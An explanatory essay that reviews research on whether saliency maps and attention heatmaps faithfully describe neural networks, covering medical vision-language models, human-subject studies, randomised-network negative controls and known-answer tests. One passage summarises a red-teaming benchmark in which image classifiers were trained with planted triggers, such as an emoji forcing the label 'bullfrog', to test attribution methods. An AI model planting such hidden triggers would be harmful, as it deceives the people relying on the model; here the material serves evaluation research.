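Newer medical systems include vision-language models, which write answers to questions about an image. Their heatmaps often show attention, the weight the model gives each patch of the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared such heatmaps with the effect of hiding each patch in turn. If attention shows what matters, hiding the brightest patches should change the answer most.

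For the medical model MedGemma-4B, however, attention was not a useful guide to which patches mattered on either of two X-ray datasets. On PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a patch was −0.098. It was also negative for two fine-tuned versions and for a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Integrated gradients did no better on the MedGemma models. On X-rays from Vietnam, the correlation for MedGemma's attention was slightly positive, at 0.061, so the sign depends on the dataset.

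The model LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but this was because it barely used the X-ray. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so hiding a patch had almost no effect. A heatmap drawn over the X-ray still suggests that the model used it.

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, whose maps matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did. The contrast with the language models is weaker than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest. The brightest point fell inside the outline for 37.5 percent of findings with one classifier, and at least as often with MedGemma's gradient-weighted attention maps. The strongest evidence against the language models' heatmaps comes from occlusion, but the table of those results includes no classifiers. Occlusion is also an imperfect test because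 grey squares do not occur in real X-rays, and hiding one patch may not change the output if neighbouring patches contain the same evidence.

### Guidance for hospitals

According to Chapagai and colleagues, international consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six principles. Saporta and colleagues mention an argument that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They add that many large vendors of chest X-ray software already show where a finding is. A general requirement to explain does not specify whether a heatmap is enough, and a vendor could try to meet it with a map that barely changes when the network is random.

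An entry in the Radiological Society of North America's online catalogue of AI resources, *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, recommends validating saliency methods before relying on them and advises caution with the common ones. It lists researchers as the intended users and excludes use for decision support. The entry describes Zhang and colleagues' measure and is not the society's policy.

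Chapagai and colleagues would monitor a deployed network by its confidence instead of its saliency maps. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to detect or outline disease if the aim is to show where the disease is. A hospital can check such a network's boxes directly against radiologists' marks, though the boxes do not explain why a separate classifier reached its diagnosis.

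## Do viewers notice when a map carries no information?

Similarity scores compare one map with another, so they can't show whether a map would mislead a person. Testing that takes experiments with people, and few of these have included networks with random weights. In one experiment, participants rejected networks with some random weights because the predictions were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. In another, randomly generated maps did not significantly change people's trust in a model. None of the experiments described here used a network whose weights were all random.

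### Networks with random weights or shuffled labels

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) recruited 54 people through a North American university's mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. More than 80 percent reported experience with machine learning. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, each with the network's prediction and a saliency map made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how ready the network was to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

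The network was a ResNet-50 that distinguishes ten breeds. Participants judged a normal version and four defective ones:

- one whose last layer had random weights
- one trained on randomly assigned labels
- one trained on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas
- the normal network applied to breeds it had never seen

Participants firmly rejected the network with the random last layer. They also rejected the label-shuffled network, giving it average ratings of 1.31 with SmoothGrad maps and 1.94 with integrated gradients. Their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

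This leaves open whether people can recognise a random network from its maps. Every participant also saw the network's predictions, and a network that guesses among ten breeds is right only about one time in ten, so participants could identify it without looking at a map. The test of random weights was also mild, because only the last layer was randomised. Adebayo and colleagues chose methods that had done comparatively well in randomisation tests, which left out guided backpropagation.

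The network that relied on backgrounds is a better test of whether people use the maps. The researchers tested it on pictures with the same backgrounds as in training, so its predictions should mostly have been right. The table gives the average ratings.

| Maps | Normal network | Network relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

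With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the defective network at least 1.5 points lower than the normal one, and most said the map did not highlight what they expected. The paper's summary that "subjects fail to identify defective models using attributions" is therefore too strong for these two methods, though some participants would still have recommended the defective network. The summary does fit integrated gradients, where the defective network scored slightly higher than the normal one.

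Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could check them. Most people can learn to tell a pug from a Saint Bernard. It is unclear what participants would do when they don't know the answer, which is when people are most likely to need a map.

A separate measurement suggests that the maps alone would not help viewers much. The researchers compared maps of clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on ImageNet photographs. For integrated gradients, the structural similarity was 0.67, while the rank correlation was about zero. The shared black backgrounds probably account for some of the visual similarity, but viewers see those backgrounds too, and the researchers warn against judging such maps by eye.

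### Maps that ignore the model

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised controlled trial in which people guessed strangers' ages from photographs. They chose this task because people and networks are both fairly good but not excellent at it, and they often disagree. People also can't easily check their answers. Some participants saw maps explaining an accurate model, some saw maps explaining an inaccurate one, and some saw maps generated at random, without regard to the photograph.

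Seeing the model's prediction made people's estimates more accurate. Adding a map of any kind did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust in the model. This is the most direct evidence that a map can carry no information without lowering viewers' accuracy or trust. People may not have noticed that the random maps were meaningless, or they may have noticed and ignored all the maps. In the second case, showing people a map does little harm or good, whatever its quality.

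The random maps in this trial also differ from a random network's map because they had nothing to do with the photograph. Gradient times input and integrated gradients can reproduce the outline of a face even when the network's weights are random. If highlights in arbitrary places did not lower people's trust in a model, a neat outline seems even less likely to.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to such an outline. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and measured how well maps taught them to predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each. They then predicted its decisions for seven new pictures without maps, and repeated the whole procedure twice with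 other pictures. About 30 people took part in each group, and nobody was in more than one.

One group saw no maps, and six groups saw maps from different attribution methods. The remaining group saw a map of what stands out visually in the picture, computed without the classifier. Colin and colleagues included it to check whether even an uninformative map helps by making people pay more attention.

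In each of three tasks, participants predicted a classifier's decisions. The first classifier was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of decisions that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

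| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Computed from the picture alone | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

On the first two tasks, people learned something about the classifier from the maps that depended on it, but not from the map that was independent of it. Grad-CAM raised accuracy on huskies and wolves by about 21 percentage points. So some saliency maps contain information that ordinary people can use, and the benefit doesn't come only from having a colourful picture to look at.

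Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence for this is weak. Participants who saw the map that did not depend on the classifier were three or four points less accurate than those who saw no map on two tasks, and 1.5 points more accurate on the third. The researchers report no significant difference between the two groups. They did not ask participants whether they trusted the map or thought anything was wrong with it.

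None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the classifier uses the ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. The researchers tested this explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps tended to be less useful when the regions were more alike. The same problem could arise with chest X-rays, where two diseases may affect the same part of the lung. When genuine maps help so little, viewers would not notice an empty one just because it was unhelpful.

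The team also compared usefulness with faithfulness, measured by a deletion test. More faithful methods were not more useful, and some of the least useful had among the best faithfulness scores. This comparison covers only six methods, and deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as proof that a map will help people. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, since the map computed from the picture alone, which cannot be relied on to describe any classifier, was useless.

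Saliency maps can also leave people's confidence unchanged. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted how a classifier would handle new pictures. They mentioned more of the highlighted features when they had seen saliency maps, but their confidence was about the same with and without them, typically "slightly confident". Their predictions were right for 79.4 percent of the pictures in which the classifier correctly recognised the object, but for only 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of the objects it missed.

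### Which maps look right to people?

A viewer who can't inspect the network can still judge whether the highlights fall on the right object. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* examines how people make this judgement. Ninety participants, split equally into three groups, saw Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that show or hide each pixel. For each of 60 maps, each participant saw nine versions with different display settings and selected all those that captured the object in the photograph.

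People were more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object and 2.41 when the map missed part of the object. For the maps that spilled over, the average was 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. Heatmaps and contours show which parts are less important, so viewers can discount a faint highlight outside the object, whereas every visible pixel in a mask looks equally important.

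All these maps came from a trained network, and the participants judged only whether the highlights matched the object. The researchers also computed maps for the network's other top guesses, so many of the maps did not explain the object's own class. Participants could therefore judge a map for "grass" to be a good match for a beagle if it covered the dog.

The results give mixed hints about whether viewers would accept a random network's map. People tend to accept maps that cover the whole object, and the multiplier in integrated gradients can produce such maps. But people accepted fewer maps when the highlights were scattered and uneven, and a random network's map is often grainy. The experiment can't show which tendency would be stronger, because Grad-CAM maps are so smooth.

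*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of ratings. The researchers trained 24 annotators in India, who rated 21,100 explanations of image classifiers. Five people answered six questions about each explanation, which gave 633,000 ratings. One question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the predicted class, which directly measures plausibility. Another was whether the explanation could be trusted.

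Annotators gave similar answers to these two questions, averaging 2.83 and 2.82 out of 5. Their ratings were almost unrelated to faithfulness. The appendix to the 2024 preprint of the same paper compares these ratings with four versions of a faithfulness score. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.11, so faithfulness accounted for about 1 percent of the variation at best. The researchers don't find this surprising, since people can't see what happens inside a network. But it means a rating of "can be trusted" is a poor guide to whether a map describes the model.

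It is less certain that annotators simply gave higher ratings to maps that matched their expectations. Fifteen of them also described what they would look for in each picture and drew boxes around it. They rated verbal explanations slightly higher when these resembled their own, but their ratings of saliency maps were not correlated with the amount of highlighting inside their boxes.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a network to predict the ratings, which makes it possible to see what happens when a method aims only to please people. They modified RISE, which weights each of its random masks by the classifier's score, and mixed this score with the predicted human rating:

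weight = λ · (predicted rating) + (1 − λ) · (classifier's score)

At λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. At λ = 1, the classifier's score is not used, so the classifier can influence the map only through the class it predicted. The table shows the results for a picture of a room and one of a Renaissance building.

| | Predicted rating, λ = 0 | Predicted rating, λ = 1 | Faithfulness, λ = 0 | Faithfulness, λ = 1 |
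|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 4.13 | 4.32 | 0.098 | 0.033 |
| Building | 2.82 | 3.15 | 0.069 | 0.067 |

In both cases, the map that ignored the classifier's scores had the higher predicted rating. Its faithfulness was two thirds lower for the room but almost unchanged for the building. These are two examples, and the predicted ratings have a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with real ones. When the researchers chose the genuine map with the highest predicted rating for each picture, average faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.058 to 0.063. So people don't necessarily prefer unfaithful maps, but their preferences don't protect against a method designed to exploit them.

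Trust ratings can also fail to distinguish methods that differ greatly in how much they depend on the network. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in an online experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology (168 in the methods section). Each participant saw maps from only one method. In each of twelve rounds, they looked at three pictures of one class with their maps, estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six more pictures it would get right.

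| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than either of the other methods, but participants trusted all three equally. They did not trust guided backpropagation less, even though it depends only weakly on the later layers. However, participants couldn't compare it with another method, and the results are uncertain enough that trust could have differed by about a third of a point. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM improved people's estimates or the other methods made them worse.

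Kares and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did best on four of seven mathematical measures. The count may be five, because they treat a low sparseness score as a sign of a concise map, while the 2024 preprint, which used the same software library, describes higher scores as sparser. Either way, guided backpropagation was not the method that helped people most.

One of the seven measures is the share of the highlighting that falls inside a box around the object. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people's estimates were more accurate for classes where this share was higher. They may have assumed that a network is accurate when its map covers the object. That assumption is sensible for a trained network, but it would lead people to expect high accuracy from a random network whose map traces the object, when its actual accuracy is close to zero.

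### Doctors and chest X-rays

Expertise may not help people spot a bad map. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that it can make people overlook a warning. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Depending on the task, the classifiers distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, monarch butterflies from viceroys, or male monarchs from females.

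Participants first classified each picture themselves. They then saw a saliency map with a score for its faithfulness to the model, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The researchers explained beforehand what this score meant. The map highlighted either the features an expert would use or an irrelevant part of the picture. In each task, each participant saw all four combinations of score and highlighted region, each presented as a different classifier with 97 percent accuracy.

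On the X-rays, the doctors tended to trust and recommend a classifier whose map highlighted the diseased area, even when the score indicated that the map misrepresented the classifier. The students, who could not read the X-rays, tended to rely on the score, although not all of their results were statistically significant.

The butterfly tasks helped show whether this was due to medical training or knowledge of the subject. When the researchers taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females, the pattern reversed, with the students relying on the highlights and the doctors on the score. When both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, both behaved like experts. So people who know what a good answer looks like seem to check the map against that knowledge and give less weight to other information.

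This matters for the proposal to print figures beside a map, because the figures can only help if viewers give them weight, and these doctors had a clear warning. But the experiment was artificial. Han and colleagues drew the maps by hand, the classifiers did not exist, and the doctors had only just learned what the score meant. Someone told that a classifier is 97 percent accurate could also reasonably recommend it despite a poor explanation. The experiment measured willingness to recommend a classifier, not the accuracy of diagnoses, so it can't show whether patients would have been harmed.

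In other experiments, doctors did not have to decide whether a map carried any information about the network. The ophthalmologists who compared displays of retinal maps said which they preferred, and the radiologists who looked for altered X-rays were judging the X-rays, not the maps.

### From misleading maps to random networks

Only Adebayo and colleagues showed people maps from networks with random weights or shuffled labels, and people didn't need the maps to tell that these networks were faulty, because the predictions were wrong. The random maps in the age-guessing trial and the map computed from the picture alone were also uninformative, but they accompanied classifiers that worked. The remaining experiments used either genuine maps of trained networks or drawings.

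Experiments with biased networks are weak evidence of whether people would recognise a random one. A map of a network that relies on snow highlights the snow, and a viewer who expected it to highlight the husky can notice that something is wrong. A random network's map may instead outline the husky, so people who recognise a biased network could easily miss a random one. They would probably do worse with random networks than these experiments suggest.

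A company is unlikely to sell a network with random weights, because the simplest test would reveal its bad predictions. But it could well sell an accurate network with an attribution method whose maps hardly depend on the network, which makes this the more realistic danger. Users would then see sensible predictions beside plausible pictures, much as in the experiments of Chu and colleagues and Kares and colleagues, where people trusted the model about as much whichever maps they saw.

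These results make it likely that many viewers would not notice an uninformative map, but none of the experiments measured how many. To do that, researchers would have to hide the predictions, show people maps of the same picture from a trained network and a random one, and ask them which is which.

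## How can one check that the structure in a map comes from the model?

A viewer cannot tell from a single map which parts of it would appear with any network. A developer with access to the network can find out by computing the same map for networks that have learned nothing. This is like a negative control in a laboratory, where scientists run their whole procedure on something that cannot show the effect and treat whatever they still find as an artefact.

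*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a negative control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the usual way. They found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

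### Random copies as a negative control

The same paper sets out a general test for explanations of neural networks. Adapted to saliency maps, it has five steps:

1. Choose the control. A fully random copy keeps only the architecture. A copy with random late layers also keeps the edge and texture filters that the network learned. A label-shuffled network also keeps the effects of training itself.
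2. Choose a number T that measures the structure of interest, such as the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on a bird's head. This has to happen before anyone looks at the maps.
3. Compute T for the trained network's map and for the maps of B control networks. The picture, class, baseline and any smoothing stay the same throughout.
4. Count the control maps whose T is at least as large as the trained map's, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).
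5. Display the trained map beside several control maps, all on the trained map's colour scale and with different colours for positive and negative values.

If the trained network came from the same distribution as the control networks, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time. With B controls, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so p can reach 0.05 with 19 controls and 0.01 with 99. Random copies take little compute because they need no training, whereas each label-shuffled network needs a full training run.

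In this procedure, the trained network's map has to stand out from the controls, not merely differ from each of them. A method that produces only noise would usually fail, because its map for the trained network would look like its maps for the controls. Such a method can score well on the older randomisation tests by producing fresh noise each time, a weakness that Binder and colleagues identified.

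### An example with 19 copies

Suppose a photograph shows a pale bird against a dark sky. Integrated gradients with a black baseline highlight the bird, especially its head. The table gives invented totals of the absolute attributions in three regions of equal area, for the trained network and three of 19 random copies.

| Network | Sky | Body | Head | Bird's share of the total | Head's share of the bird |
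|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.60 | 3.40 | 6.00 | 94% | 64% |
| Random copy 1 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 94% | 48% |
| Random copy 2 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 93% | 54% |
| Random copy 3 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 96% | 48% |

If 8 of the 19 random copies give the bird at least as large a share as the trained network does, then p = (1 + 8)/20 = 0.45. The bird stands out in all these maps because its pixels are far from black, so its outline is not evidence that the trained network relies on the bird rather than the sky.

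The viewer might also conclude that the head matters more than the body. If the head's share is between 41 and 58 percent in all the random copies, none reaches 64 percent, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. Random weights rarely produce this emphasis on the head, so it probably comes from training.

On the trained map's scale, where a region total of 6.00 gets the full brightness of 255, no region of these three random maps would be brighter than 19, so they would look almost black. Also displaying each map on its own scale shows how much of the outline is common to all the maps. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer avoids an arbitrary choice of size for the random weights. A region's share of the total attribution, such as the head's, does not change when all the attributions shrink by the same factor.

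### What a small p does not prove

A p-value of 0.05 for the head does not prove that the head caused the prediction. To test that, the developer has to alter the head in the image and see whether the score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays.

The emphasis could also come from the early layers alone. Guided backpropagation maps change when the early layers become random but hardly change when the later ones do, so they could differ from fully random controls without reflecting how the network distinguishes classes. Repeating the test with copies in which only the late layers are random would show this.

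A large p, such as 0.45, leaves open whether the network uses the bird. A correct map for a trained network can resemble a random network's map when the picture contains one obvious object, which was also Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the original tests.

Testing every pixel separately would repeat the mistake with the salmon. A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and about 2,500 of them would reach p ≤ 0.05 by chance. The developer can avoid this by choosing one region in advance or using a single T for the whole map, such as its average distance from the other maps.

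Finally, the size of the difference matters more than p. We already know that the trained network is not random, so a sensitive enough T will detect some difference, perhaps only in how grainy the maps are. In the example, the head share is 64 percent, against about 50 percent in the controls. This is a moderate change, much smaller than the bright bird in the map would suggest to a viewer.

### Two repaired randomisation tests

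Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. They accepted two of Binder and colleagues' criticisms: that similarity measures give noisy maps better scores, and that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers working. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes the two new versions of the test and their results.

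The Smooth test removes noise from the maps before comparing them. It adds random noise to a picture 50 times, averages the resulting maps for the original network and for the randomised one, and measures how similar the two averages are. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up. On ImageNet photographs, the similarity hardly changed for guided backpropagation but rose strongly for gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which means that these two did worse than before. Noise had therefore improved the gradient methods' earlier scores, but removing it only reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

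The order of randomisation made a large difference to the maps. They changed faster when Hedström and colleagues randomised the layers from the bottom up than from the top down, although accuracy fell to chance after a single layer in both cases. This was true even of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, whose maps had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation.

The Efficient test drops similarity altogether. It sorts the attributions of each map into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of pixels in bin j. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

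score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Suppose a trained network's map has eight pixels, six in one bin and two in another, so H is 0.56. If the random network's map has two pixels in each of four bins, H is 1.39 and the score is about 1.5. The reasoning is that a random network is less certain of its output, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

In this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reversed the original result. No method was best on every network and dataset. In some settings, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a control made of random numbers.

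Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, by checking whether small disturbances leave the results unchanged and severe ones change them. Averaged over their 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, the scores are 0.65 for the Efficient test, 0.62 for the Smooth test and 0.61 for the original, where 1 is perfect. The improvement is small, and they report that not all the differences are statistically significant.

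Other researchers have adopted the Efficient test, for example in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates classifiers of remote-sensing images. But the Efficient test is a poor measure of perceptual correspondence, because entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. Rearranging the eight pixels in the example would not change either value of H. A random network's map could therefore show a recognisable bird and still get a good score.

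### Retraining also changes the map

Chance also affects trained networks, because training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of the pictures. All had an accuracy between 87.4 and 89.1 percent, yet their gradient maps of the same picture could look quite different. For one picture of a golf ball, the area highlighted in a single network's map had almost no overlap with the area highlighted in the average map.

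To measure this, the researchers computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each pixel's attribution across the networks. The signal-to-noise ratio is ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. When the ratio is below 1, the differences between the networks' maps are larger than what the maps have in common. The table gives the average ratios on Imagenette. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and the SmoothGrad row shows a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

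| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Only Grad-CAM had a ratio clearly above 1. But when a map has no negative values, as is normal for Grad-CAM because of its final ReLU, noise alone can produce a ratio above 1. For example, noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29 at every pixel, which gives a ratio of 1.73. The researchers also checked structural similarity on four pictures, and it ranked the methods in much the same way. Grad-CAM is therefore probably steadier than the others, though the ratio may overstate the difference. An edge detector would be steadier still, even though it ignores the network.

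Averaging the maps of n networks raises the ratio by a factor of √n. With 30 networks, the gradient's ratio on ResNet-18 goes from 0.59 to about 3.2. This takes a lot of computation, and it removes only the differences between networks. If the photograph produces the same outline in every map, averaging absolute values preserves that outline and even makes it cleaner, so the average needs a negative control as well.

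Whether this variation is an error depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues are mainly concerned with scientists who train a network to learn about the world, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. If the head's share of the bird ranged from 45 to 70 percent across equally accurate networks, scientists could learn little about how to recognise birds from a share of 64 percent in one of them. That figure could still correctly describe that one network. A hospital that wants to know why its own system flagged an X-ray needs that system's map, because the average over 30 others could hide the fault it is looking for.

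### Letting the classes compete for pixels

One can also try to remove the structure that comes from the photograph instead of testing for it. Gupta and Arora noticed that gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3 show the 3 clearly whichever digit they are meant to explain. Their method therefore keeps only the pixels for which the predicted class has the highest positive or the lowest negative attribution. The table shows four pixels from an invented network that predicts "junco".

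| Pixel | Junco | Robin | Boat | Value in the final junco map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Branch | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sky | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The branch disappears, as it should if its attribution only reflects the brightness of the photograph. The wing also disappears, even though it supports "junco" almost as strongly as the beak and helps to rule out "boat". The attributions for "junco" originally add up to its score of 1.8, and those that remain add up to 0.7. The final map therefore shows only which pixels favour "junco" over every other class.

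Gupta and Arora randomised a network's weights, which left the maps almost blank. They also trained a network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels until it predicted more than 98 percent of those labels correctly. A digit 3 remained visible with ordinary gradient times input but vanished with competition. For LRP on photographs, competition made the shape of a bird much fainter but did not remove it.

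The objection to such repairs is that a method can pass a randomisation test without describing the network any better. For example, a method could copy the edges of the photograph and brighten the centre in proportion to the network's confidence. Its map would have a bright centre, where the object usually is, for a confident trained network but not for random networks with no confidence. The method would pass the negative control with 19 copies, and also the older test if the brightening were strong enough, but its maps would contain no information about which pixels mattered.

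Gupta and Arora's method is much better than this because the values it keeps are real attributions. They also give a simplified model in which the kept pixels retain a substantial part of the trained network's score. But random networks produce blank maps because of the selection rule and the number of classes, so these blank maps are not evidence that the method keeps the right pixels in a trained network. The experiments only show example maps and do not test faithfulness. The Efficient test would even give these maps a bad score, since a nearly blank map has almost no entropy.

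Binder and colleagues found disagreement between randomisation tests and tests of faithfulness, which supports the objection. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists the randomisation test under fidelity, which makes this disagreement easy to overlook.

### Tests with known answers

Faithfulness is easier to judge when researchers build the network so that they know part of the correct answer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, did this with a test called DiFull. They put four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classifier at the end. The score for the top left photograph therefore cannot depend on any pixel in the other three, so any attribution to those pixels is wrong. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left,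 to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class whether or not the network used it.

The gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were almost perfect, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages the gradient over the whole grid before multiplying by the feature map. If the gradient is 0.4 in the top left quarter and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.1, and a feature with a strength of 5 in both photographs contributes 0.5 to the map in both. RISE also highlighted disconnected photographs, because its random masks often hide parts of several photographs at once.

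These results are almost the reverse of those from the randomisation tests, in which Grad-CAM did well and guided backpropagation did badly. The two kinds of test detect different faults. A gradient-based method would pass DiFull even on a random network, because disconnected pixels have zero gradient whatever the weights are. DiFull also cannot test whether the attributions within the correct photograph are right, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

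Planting a fault in a network tests whether the structure in a map comes from the model. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers to respond to certain triggers. For example, when a smiley emoji was pasted anywhere in a picture, the network predicted "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time. The researchers blurred the edges of the patches so that the network would not simply learn to react to sharp borders. They then applied 16 attribution methods to pictures with a patch and compared the maps with the patch's true position.

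The results depended on how the maps were scored. An earlier version of the benchmark used the average absolute difference between the map and a mask with the value 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most methods scored better than an edge detector most of the time, but all except one almost always scored worse than a blank map. The later version used the correlation with the mask, and most methods struggled to score better than the edge detector.

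A saliency map can score worse than a blank map and still show the patch clearly. The patches measured 64 × 64 pixels in pictures of 224 × 224, or 8.2 percent of the area, so a blank map has an average error of only 0.082. A map with 0.5 on the patch and 0.05 everywhere else has a higher error, 0.087, although the patch is ten times as bright as its surroundings and viewers would easily see it. The map's correlation with the mask is 1. The comparison with the edge detector is therefore more damaging, because an edge detector contains no information about the trigger.

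The mask also only approximates the correct answer. A network may recognise the emoji by its eyes alone. Some of the planted triggers work only in pictures of one class, such as a green star on a wallet, so the wallet matters too. A useful control would be a map of the same picture for a network without the planted fault. If the patch is just as bright in that map, its brightness does not come from the fault.

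### Random controls for other interpretability methods

The same problem arises in language models, where no images are involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model. For grammatical word classes, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words and passed through random layers, much as a photograph's outline passes into a random network's map. A trained Pythia model did pass this check when probes predicted the locations of places from their names, as its final layers clearly outperformed copies with random layers.

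Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In many settings, automatically generated explanations scored similarly on how well they fitted the features of random and trained Pythia models. A random control is therefore still needed when an automatic score replaces the human viewer, and Heap and colleagues recommend including one routinely.

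Some researchers now require that a method pass control tests before anyone uses it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) prescribes nine checks to run before interpreting a model's neurons. Seven only describe the limits of the measurement. The other two are negative controls, and if either fails, nobody should interpret the result. These controls use corrupted data and random sets of examples, so they would not replace a comparison with random networks.
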